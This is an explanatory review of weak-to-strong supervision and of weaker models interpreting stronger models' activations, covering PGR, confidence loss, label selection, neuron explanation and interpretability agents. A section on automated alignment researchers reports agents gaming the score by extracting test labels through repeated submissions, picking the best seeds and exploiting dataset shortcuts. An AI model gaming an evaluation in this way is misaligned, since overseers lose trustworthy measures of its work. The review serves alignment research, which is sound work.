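# Analogies and disanalogies between weak-to-strong supervision and weak-to-strong interpretation

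## What are the two setups, and what would it mean for findings to transfer?

Weak-to-strong supervision trains a more capable AI model on labels produced by a less capable one. In weak-to-strong interpretation, a less capable model examines the internal workings of a more capable one and reports what it finds. Researchers at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong supervision in 2023, and it now has its own literature. "Weak-to-strong interpretation" is only a descriptive label. Researchers build AI systems that study the internal workings of other AI systems, but they don't use that name, and sometimes the stronger model does the studying. For example, Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* cites work in which GPT-4 explained single neurons of the much older and smaller GPT-2.

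Both setups belong to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and both respond to the same concern. People steer today's models mostly by judging their outputs, which works only while people can tell good outputs from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether such code does what the user asked, or whether it is safe to run.

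One example can introduce both setups. Suppose a small and a large language model each receive a long program and the statement "This program never deletes a file outside its own folder." The statement is false because a rarely used branch deep in the program deletes something elsewhere. The large model can follow the program that far, but the small one can't and relies on the reassuring comments at the top. The problem is how to use the small model to find out whether the large model regards the statement as false.

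One could ask the large model directly, but its answer may not match what it has worked out. A language model that has had only its initial training continues text in the style of its training data and does not readily follow instructions. Burns and colleagues list whether a statement is true among the things they would most like to elicit from a very capable model. They also distinguish honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which is reporting what is so. If the large model is mistaken about the program, an honest answer will be false.

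### The weaker model as supervisor

In weak-to-strong supervision, the small model is the supervisor and the large model is the student. Burns and colleagues start with two pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text. They fine-tune the small one, training it further on one task with correct labels. They then record its predictions on new examples, including the wrong ones, and use these as weak labels. Next they fine-tune the large model on the weak labels and test it against the correct answers. For comparison, they also fine-tune the large model on correct labels. The resulting score is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model knows about the task.

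In the running example, the supervisor labels many false statements as true because the comments misled it. The student could learn to make the same mistakes, predicting what the supervisor would say. Or the labels could lead it to use its existing representation of whether a statement is true, so that it disagrees with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues thought this second outcome possible because a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only be needed for elicitation, which means getting a model to use or reveal knowledge it already has.

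Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its supervisor. They usually measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the strong ceiling's gain over the supervisor.

### The weaker model as interpreter

In weak-to-strong interpretation, the interpreter is the small model, or a software agent built on it. It studies the large model, called the target, without training it. The interpreter works with the target's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. At each layer, a language model has a list of *d* activations for each word or piece of a word. This list is a point *h* in a *d*-dimensional space, and the interpreter tries to find which aspects of *h* correspond to which properties of the text.

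In practice, "feature" mostly means a direction in that space that tends to correspond to some property of the input or output. If *w* is the direction for "this statement is false", the projection *w·h* is a number that roughly measures how strongly the target represents falsehood at that point. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow features to have shapes other than straight directions, but require them to affect the model's behaviour as well as predict the concept. They count the idea that concepts lie along straight directions among the field's unproven hypotheses, so falsehood may not have such a direction.

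The common tool for looking inside a model is a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations. In the running example, one collects labeled statements about programs, runs each through the target, stores *h*, and fits the probe to predict the label from *h*. A linear probe computes *w·h + b* and classifies the statement as false when the result exceeds zero. An even simpler method sets *w* to the average *h* over false statements minus the average over true ones.

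A probe that scores well shows that the information can be decoded from the target's activations, but not that the target uses it. The probe may also have picked up something that accompanies falsehood in the examples, such as the length of the program. Barez and colleagues describe two checks. One is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, its success on the real labels is little evidence about the target. The other is to remove the probe's direction from the activations, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*, and see whether the target's behaviour changes. A change suggests that the information mattered, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't, since the target may hold the same information in a second place.

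All of this requires white-box access, meaning that one can inspect a model's weights and activations. With black-box access one sees only inputs and outputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two in an experiment where an agent built on GPT-5 had to identify a model's fine-tuning objective. One version of the agent could question the model and also received readouts from its activations, while the black-box version could only question it. The procedure was otherwise the same, so a difference in their grades reflects how much the readouts helped.

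Interpreters also differ in how much of the investigation they do themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a language model receives finished experimental outputs and describes a component in a single pass. Agents can also test their explanations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents a system with a sub-agent that forms a hypothesis about what drives a feature, tries to disprove it, and revises it. Such an agent might take our program, write a version without the stray deletion, check that the target's "false" reading disappears for that version, and only then report that the target regards the original statement as false.

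### The two side by side

| | Weak-to-strong supervision | Weak-to-strong interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Job of the weaker model | Judges the statements | Examines the stronger model |
| What passes between the two | Labels, from weaker to stronger | Activations, from stronger to weaker |
| Who learns | The student | Nobody, or the interpreter |
| Who stays fixed | The supervisor, once it has produced the labels | The target |
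| What comes out | A changed model that judges statements | A report on an unchanged model |
| Whose computation gives the final answer | The stronger model's | The weaker model's |

Some experiments combine elements of both setups. In a variant of their main procedure, Burns and colleagues freeze the strong model and train only a linear classifier on top of it, using the weak model's labels. They describe this as supervision, but the classifier is also a probe on the strong model's activations. Of the experiments described here, this one falls most clearly between the two setups. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report training methods that combine the setups differently. One method fits a probe to the strong model's internal representations and uses it to decide which weak labels to trust.

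Interpretation has mixed cases too. Some interpreters are language models that researchers have fine-tuned to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain words, so these interpreters do learn. Barez and colleagues point out that many of them start as copies of the target, which makes it doubtful that they are weaker in any useful sense. After explaining a model, the agent that Barez proposes would repair the model by permanently editing it, so interpretation would also produce a changed model.

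### Why anyone would want findings to transfer

Some plans for alignment would hand much of the research to AI systems. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) argued that "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains would be enough for the work, and that they should be easier to align than general-purpose or much smarter ones. A later plan, OpenAI's *Introducing superalignment*, aimed to build a roughly human-level automated researcher that would then help align far more capable systems. It listed an automated search for "problematic internals" as one way to validate a model. Neither document says outright that a weaker agent will read a stronger model's activations, but this follows fairly directly from the plans. If the automated researcher is about as able as a person, and the systems it studies are much more able, then any interpretability work it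 does on them is weak-to-strong.

A weaker agent is appealing because it may be less dangerous. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that any model capable enough to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it is poorly aligned. The agent has to be weak enough to trust and still strong enough to be useful, and it is far from obvious that such an agent exists.

Weak-to-strong generalization raises the hope that a weak model's inspection of a strong model, like its flawed labels, can bring out more than the weak model itself knows. Burns and colleagues do not argue for this. Their plan keeps the two techniques separate, with weak-to-strong methods as one way to train a model and interpretability as one way to check the result. A forum post, *W2SG introduction*, which its author calls naive and exploratory, suggests that weak-to-strong methods might train models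 to explain patterns of neural activation, and that interpretability might help people understand models trained with weak supervision. Its section for comparing the two approaches contains only "TBD". Nobody seems to have written a full comparison, so most of the comparison here has to be inferred from separate bodies of work, and these inferences deserve less confidence than the findings they are based on.

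The small model also plays a different role in each setup. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, presents the supervision experiments as an analogy in which the small model stands in for humans, who will one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. In the plans for automated research, the weaker interpreter would itself be an AI system, so doubts about whether small models make the same sort of mistakes as people matter less. However, findings about producing labels may not tell us anything about reading activations.

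### Three things that could transfer

Burns and colleagues call an experimental setup analogous to a future problem if its results do not rely on assumptions that will later fail. By the same test, a finding about supervision transfers to interpretation to the extent that the assumptions behind it also hold for interpretation. A "finding" can mean the phenomenon, the methods or the way of measuring success, and any one of these could transfer without the others.

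The phenomenon is that the result exceeds the weaker party's own ability. This is clear in supervision, because both models do the same job and we can compare their scores. In interpretation the jobs differ, because the target judges programs and the interpreter judges the target. The interpreter might correctly report that the target judges our statement false, even if the interpreter would have called the statement true after reading the program itself. That would be a real gain but not a mysterious one, just as a person can read a thermometer without being able to judge the temperature by hand.

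It is much less clear that the report could exceed the interpreter's ability to interpret. Suppose the interpreter finds a direction that represents "most readers would call this false" and mistakes it for "this is false". The target cannot correct the resulting report, whereas a student can override a bad label because its own computation produces the final answer. This difference is the main reason for caution about the analogy, though it is inferred from how the two setups are built and needs checking against evidence.

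Whether the methods transfer is a separate question. Burns and colleagues tried, among other methods, adding a term to the training objective that favours confident answers, even when these contradict the supervisor. This method requires a student that is being trained, so it has no obvious use in interpretation unless someone trains a probe or an explainer model. They also tried bootstrapping, in which a weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. One can imagine a similar chain of interpreters, although each would have to pass on something other than labels.

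Calculating PGR requires three scores on one scale and an answer key. For interpretation, the floor might be the interpreter with black-box access, and the ceiling a much stronger interpreter with the same white-box access. The answer key is harder to get. Careful testing can establish whether the program deletes files elsewhere, but not whether the target *regards* the statement as false, since the target may be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the answer themselves. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they knew the true fine-tuning objective, and a second model graded the agent's hypothesis against it. This gives a usable score, but only for things that somebody has deliberately put into the model.

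## What have experiments with weak labels shown?

In almost every setting that Burns and colleagues tried in 2023, the student outperformed its supervisor. The gain varied a lot between tasks and was smallest on the one closest to real alignment work. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect on open models. They have also found conditions where it disappears and methods that come close to the strong ceiling on particular datasets.

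### Measuring the gain

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. For each language task, they split the labeled data in half, trained the supervisor on one half, and had it label the other half for the student. Its labels were probabilities, so it might have given our statement about the program a 0.7 chance of being true.

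During development, the researchers set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to avoid developing methods that suited only the cases they had been looking at.

As a formula, the performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor judges 60% of statements about programs correctly, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would get 0%, and one that fell to 57% accuracy would get −10%. The PGR is harder to interpret when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 72%, a one-point improvement, which chance differences between training runs could easily produce, also gives a PGR of 50%.

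### Language tasks, chess and chatbot preferences

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned each one into yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score about 50%. Even students trained with many orders of magnitude more compute than a very weak supervisor recovered more than 20% of the gap. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students.

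Weak supervision worked less well on chess, where the models received the moves of a game so far and had to produce the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the pattern on language tasks. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students play worse than they had before fine-tuning.

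The third task was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. This is the most worrying result, since reward modelling is part of how developers align chatbots in practice. An extra round of training on the text of the conversations, without any preference labels, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. But people or stronger models had written some of those responses, so the text may have helped the student in ways that a weak supervisor could not.

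Students fall short partly because they gradually learn their supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to drop before the student had gone through the training data once. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the best point made PGR about 15 points higher on language tasks than at the end of training, and about 5 points higher on reward modelling. Stopping there isn't a usable method, because finding the best point requires the correct answers that the supervisor was supposed to replace.

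Theorists have since derived a similar pattern in simplified models of learning. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that weak labels can help a student if pretraining has already brought it close enough to the right solution. The student's performance then improves for a while and levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) identifies conditions under which the student improves only if the number of weak labels lies within a certain range, so adding more can remove the gain. Under other conditions, more labels help if the student is large enough. The exact thresholds are specific to the simplified models, but the general finding that more weak supervision is not always better is consistent with the experiments.

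### Letting the student disagree

The most successful fix that Burns and colleagues found for language tasks was the auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Let *q* be the supervisor's probability that a statement is true and *s* the student's. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy

CE(*s*, *q*) = −*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*)

which is smallest when *s* = *q*, that is, when the student agrees with the supervisor exactly. The confidence loss adds a second term:

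*L* = (1 − α) · CE(*s*, *q*) + α · CE(*s*, *ŝ*)

Here *ŝ* is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 if *s* is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's answer counts relative to the supervisor's. It starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold changes with each batch so that exactly half of the batch's examples count as true.

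The two terms together have the same effect as training the student towards a single mixed target, (1 − α)*q* + α*ŝ*. In our example, the supervisor relies on the comments and gives the false statement about the program a probability of 0.7, while the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. Ordinary training would pull the student up towards 0.7. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so the student becomes slightly *more* confident that the statement is false. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.35, so the student's probability moves towards the supervisor's but stays below 0.5, and the student still classifies the statement as false.

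With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the student's imitation of the supervisor's mistakes. But the formula doesn't check whether the student is right, so when the student is wrong and the supervisor is right, the second term reinforces the error. The method therefore relies on the student's own predictions being better than the labels.

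That bet seems to succeed mainly for large students. For smaller ones, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It helped little or did harm when the gap was small, and it could also do harm on datasets where larger models perform worse even with correct labels. The moving threshold requires knowing roughly how many answers should be "true", and it is only practical when there are few possible answers.

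Most of the other fixes that Burns and colleagues tried achieved little. Keeping only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. Several standard methods for reducing overfitting made no significant difference. Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size helped in chess but hardly at all on language tasks. The researchers did not tune every method fully, which may explain some of these failures.

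### Does it work on other models?

All of these results came from private models, so an independent replication was valuable. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Every model was nearly perfect on four of the 25 datasets, which left no gap to recover. PGR was above zero on each of the other 21.

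The EleutherAI team tried to improve on this, with little success. They used the trained student to relabel the data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. This gave no consistent improvement. Neither did training only on examples where the student was unsure, or several methods that used probes on the student's activations to replace or filter the labels. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but if it had no effect on average, a result at least that favourable would still occur about 13% of the time (*p* = 0.135).

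This is consistent with the 80% figure. EleutherAI estimates that its two models correspond to a region of the original experiments where the confidence loss made little difference. The team also warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

It suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, most of the remaining gap would come from things the ceiling model learned from the correct labels. This is possible, which is a weakness of the strong ceiling as a measure of what a model knew beforehand. But the suggestion is hard to extend to other tasks, because later methods have made large gains on some of them.

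### When the material is unfamiliar to the supervisor

In the original experiments, the supervisor labeled the same kind of material it had trained on. Human supervisors may have to label material unlike what they learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) give the example of a radiologist judging scans from an unfamiliar machine. To imitate this, they trained the supervisor on one kind of data and had it label another, which the student then learned from.

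They began with an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student ended up *worse* than its supervisor. They went on to compare familiar and unfamiliar material in several other settings:

| PGR from weak labels | Familiar: ordinary training | Familiar: confidence loss | Unfamiliar: ordinary training | Unfamiliar: confidence loss |
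|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 61% | 68% | 2% | 3% |
| Product reviews, Llama models | 31% | 17% | 11% | 1% |
| Product reviews, Qwen models (0.5B to 7B) | 53% | 27% | 30% | 18% |
| Response preferences (harmlessness) | 23% | not tested | 22% | not tested |

The comparison has some flaws. The familiar image result comes from everyday photographs, while the unfamiliar one is an average over wildlife, medical and satellite images. On product reviews, the supervisor and the ceiling were only about 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points apart, so small changes in accuracy produce large changes in PGR. For reviews and preferences, the students also had more training examples in the unfamiliar case, which probably made the drop look smaller than it was. Still, the collapse on images is too large for these flaws to explain. On reviews, the confidence loss did worse than ordinary training in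 both conditions, which is further evidence that it should not be a default for models of this size.

Jeon and colleagues then tried using several supervisors at once. Their method, RAVEN, first trains the student on examples where all the supervisors agree. It then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as training continues. The student usually came to put the most weight on the best supervisor, although it was never given the true labels. With three supervisors, average PGR on the unfamiliar images rose from 2% to 16%, and on the reviews it reached 75% and 86% for the two pairs of models in the table. The supervisors mostly differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures how much human experts differ. RAVEN would not help if all the supervisors made the same mistake, as ours would if they had all trusted the program's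 comments.

### Can better labels close the gap?

Another approach is to correct the labels before training on them. In label refinement, the strong model receives a question and some examples of the weak model's answers, then writes a new label. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask whether this can ever work perfectly.

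They assume that a strong model has several "concepts", or ways of answering, and picks among them according to what it sees. For a question *x*, the refined labels then follow

*q*ᵣₑ(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*) · *q̂*(*k* | *x*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*) is the chance of answer *y* under concept *k*, and *q̂*(*k* | *x*) is the weight that the strong model puts on that concept after reading the weak examples. Say that one concept is "judge what the program does" and another is "judge what its comments claim". The weak examples fit both fairly well, so the strong model might put a weight of 0.8 on the concept we want and 0.2 on the other. A fifth of its answers would then follow the wrong concept, and relabeling more questions in the same way would not change that.

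Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some error remains both with refinement and with direct training on the weak labels. They describe another procedure that would remove the error by working backwards from the observed mixture to the true one, but they present it as an ideal rather than a practical method for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on weaker models' solutions to school maths problems, and it gained no reasoning ability. The theorem's assumptions considerably simplify how language models work, but it gives a reason not to expect clever relabeling to reach the strong ceiling in general.

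Some recent results come very close to the ceiling by *selecting* labels instead. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a weak label is correct. The network takes as input the supervisor's activations at the end of each answer, which can contain information about correctness that the supervisor's stated confidence does not. They train it on one multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, then use it to pick the most trustworthy labels on others.

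In one of their experiments, the supervisor, with 1 billion parameters, scored 43.1%. The student, with 13 billion, scored 80.9% after training on the selected labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. Across eight pairs of models on these benchmarks, selected labels did as well as correct ones, within statistical error, in five cases and better in one.

The same experiment shows that PGR can overstate what weak labels contribute. The student scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning and 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels. That is a PGR of 83%, because the supervisor scored so far below the student. Yet the labels contributed only 0.9 of the 7.4 points that correct labels added. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student, and on that scale the random labels recovered 12% and the selected ones 96%. This seems the better measure of what the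 weak labels achieved, and it would be good if more papers reported it.

On competition maths, selection mattered much less. A student trained on randomly chosen labels from a supervisor that solved 4% of the test problems improved from 18.9% to 26.0%, compared with 26.6% for selected labels and 27.4% for correct ones. This shows that weak models can help with mathematical reasoning in some setups, despite the failure with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method's main limitation is that it needs correct answers for a related task. The predictions of trustworthiness carried over between benchmarks of the same format but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

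### AI agents search for better methods

In 2026 Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, search for methods. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, and shared their results on a forum. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, the kind of task on which the original experiments had produced their worst results.

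Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Some of the methods they found are quite simple. One trains the student first on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and it reached 0.68. Another estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's own predictions before any training. It then replaces the labels with corrected probabilities, trains the student on these, and repeats the process with the student's improved predictions. This method reached 0.78.

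The people and the agents did not compete on equal terms. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, a shorter summary of the study, the two people worked from promising methods in earlier research, while the agents could try anything. The agents never had the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they wanted and see the resulting PGR each time. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this let the agents tune their methods against the test set. I take the agents' PGR of 0.97 as good evidence that much better methods exist for this dataset, and as weaker evidence of how well those methods would work on fresh data.

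The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On a coding task, they wrote tests and ran the programs, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Some worked out individual test labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the PGR went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict. A later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used similar agents on other alignment problems, with a monitor that has to approve each agent's code and a separate evaluator that keeps the held-out data out of the agents' reach.

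Because some tricks exploited patterns in the maths and coding data, Wen and colleagues used those tasks only to check whether methods from the chat task would carry over. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. Another, which relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, worked on maths but failed on code, where those guesses were much poorer. Testing on somewhat different data from the same task would not have been enough, since some of the tricks also passed such tests.

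Finally, they tried the label-correcting method that had reached 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The model's untrained preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they didn't elicit those preferences properly, because they only asked the model for a one-word choice between A and B and didn't let it reason first. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one trial of one method. Still, this is the only reported attempt to use any of these methods at that scale.

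## How does a weaker model examine a stronger model's internals?

In the experiments with weak labels, the supervisor was weaker than its student. Most interpretation research instead uses an interpreter at least as strong as the target, presumably because researchers want good explanations. A weaker interpreter would still have to use the same methods, which differ a lot in what they require. An interpreter can describe what a part of the target responds to, run experiments on that part, or learn to read activations directly.

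### Describing a neuron and testing the description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation for each token (a word or piece of a word). Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. Researchers record the neuron's activations while the target model processes a large amount of text. An explainer model reads excerpts with these activations marked and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A simulator model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some new text. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), GPT-4 wrote each description from the five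 excerpts with the highest activations and predicted the activations on five to ten new excerpts.

The score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the predicted ones *p*:

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*pᵢ* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²]

where *ā* and *p̄* are the averages over all tokens. Suppose the explainer has described a neuron as responding to "words about files", and the new text is only five tokens long:

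| Token | then | delete | the | log | file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Both rows average 3. Multiplying each token's two deviations from 3 and adding the products gives 54. The squared deviations add up to 62 for the true activations and 72 for the predictions, so *r* = 54/√(62 × 72) ≈ 0.81. If the description had been "words for removing things", the simulator might have predicted 10 for "delete" and 0 for everything else, which would score 0.85. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation only measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the true values.

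A description can predict activations well and still miss what the neuron does for the target. Bills and colleagues therefore also used a more demanding test, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the target's output changed. They compared this with the change caused by replacing the activations with their average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

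A score of 1 means that the predictions can stand in for the neuron perfectly, and 0 means that they do no better than the average. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation instead, which they found tracked it reasonably well.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the same work, covers all 307,200 neurons and reports that the vast majority of their descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident.

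Part of the trouble is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. Researchers now often explain features found by a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small network that turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *f*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, write it as

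*f* = ReLU(*Wₑ*(*h* − *b*₁) + *bₑ*),  *ĥ* = *W_d* *f* + *b*₂

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to minimize ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many entries at once. Each entry of *f* is one feature. The hope is that a feature has a single meaning where a neuron has several, though in practice many features still respond to more than one thing.

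Such an autoencoder can have millions of features, so cost matters. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B explain features of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. They estimate that a million descriptions would cost $200. They also replaced the token-by-token predictions with simpler questions. In detection, a scoring model reads the description and predicts whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

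These scores can be high even when the scorer doesn't use the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions and scores. Most of the excerpts that activate a feature had been cropped so that its strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gets 97.9% balanced accuracy at fuzzing, compared with 83.8% for the language models that did the scoring, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the website's code.

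OpenAI's data has a similar flaw. For each neuron, the files list the most strongly activating excerpts first. Predicting activity on the first five excerpts and none on the rest gives a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, against 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen picked this rule after seeing the data, so the comparison is biased in its favor. The language models also showed little sign of using the fuzzing shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a score alone can't show that a description is good, so Chen recommends reporting alongside it the best score possible without reading the description.

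This method requires the small model to notice what the excerpts have in common. That is easy if they all mention files. But suppose the large model has a feature that is active when a statement about a program is false. The small model would receive a list of false statements that it couldn't distinguish from true ones, and it might explain the feature as "statements about file operations".

A correct description might still get a low score if the simulator is too weak to apply it. To predict which texts activate a feature for "false statements about programs", the simulator has to identify which statements are false, and the small model can't. This is an inference from how the method works, but Paulo and colleagues raise a closely related worry. They point out that explaining a feature by its inputs requires approximating the computation that leads up to it, which may be difficult when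 the target is highly capable.

They suggest explaining some features by their effects instead. One feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, although no simple description covers the texts that activate it. To score a description of a feature's effect, the target writes some text normally and some with the feature boosted. The scoring model reads both, and the score is how much higher the description's log probability is, on average, after the boosted text than after the normal text. If boosting a feature made our large model write "that's wrong", the small model could describe the feature without checking any programs. This form of the method seems more promising for a weak interpreter, though it only works for features with simple effects.

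### Letting the interpreter run experiments

An explainer that receives a fixed set of excerpts can't get more. If every excerpt about deleting files is also written in Python, the explainer can't tell whether the deletion or the language matters. An agent can write a new example to find out.

The first well-known system of this kind was MAIA, the multimodal automated interpretability agent, which came from MIT and studied image models. Atkinson and Feucht describe how it starts with a question, such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?", and a description of its tools. The agent runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate images from a text prompt, edit or describe images, and record experiments for later use. After seeing the activations its images produce, it plans the next experiment or writes its answer.

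The researchers evaluated the answers by comparing them with descriptions from people and from MILAN, an earlier method that produces a description in one step. A new copy of GPT-4 read each description and wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. For each description, another copy then chose from the whole pool the seven prompts whose images should activate the neuron most and the seven whose images should activate it least. If the description is good, the first seven should produce much higher activations than the other seven.

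The MIT researchers also built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. Knowing a neuron's correct description lets researchers grade an agent's answer, just as they can when they ask an agent to identify a fine-tuning objective they gave a model.

Later systems apply the idea to language models. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 proposes four explanations of a feature, writes a text that should activate the feature if a given explanation is right, and runs the text through the target model. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text. For one feature of Qwen3-4B, the existing description was "English negative contractions". GPT-5 tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to the ending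 of "can't".

Han and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with one-step descriptions that GPT-5 also wrote, on 40 features from each of three targets: Qwen3-4B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-OSS-20B. They measured whether a description helps to write new text that activates the feature, and whether it helps to predict activations on existing text. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the agent's descriptions raised the writing score from 0.12 to 0.67 and the prediction score from 0.52 to 0.68. Across all the layers tested, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.55 for writing but only from zero to 0.18 for prediction. This difference makes sense because the agent writes texts that activate the feature as it works.

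*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) describes neurons that have several meanings. GPT-4o lists everything a neuron might respond to and splits the list into single conditions. The system groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o refines one description for each group over up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight candidates, which a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to simulate neurons scores. The target models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The extra rounds raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of that increase may come from making many attempts, since the system keeps the best-scoring candidate.

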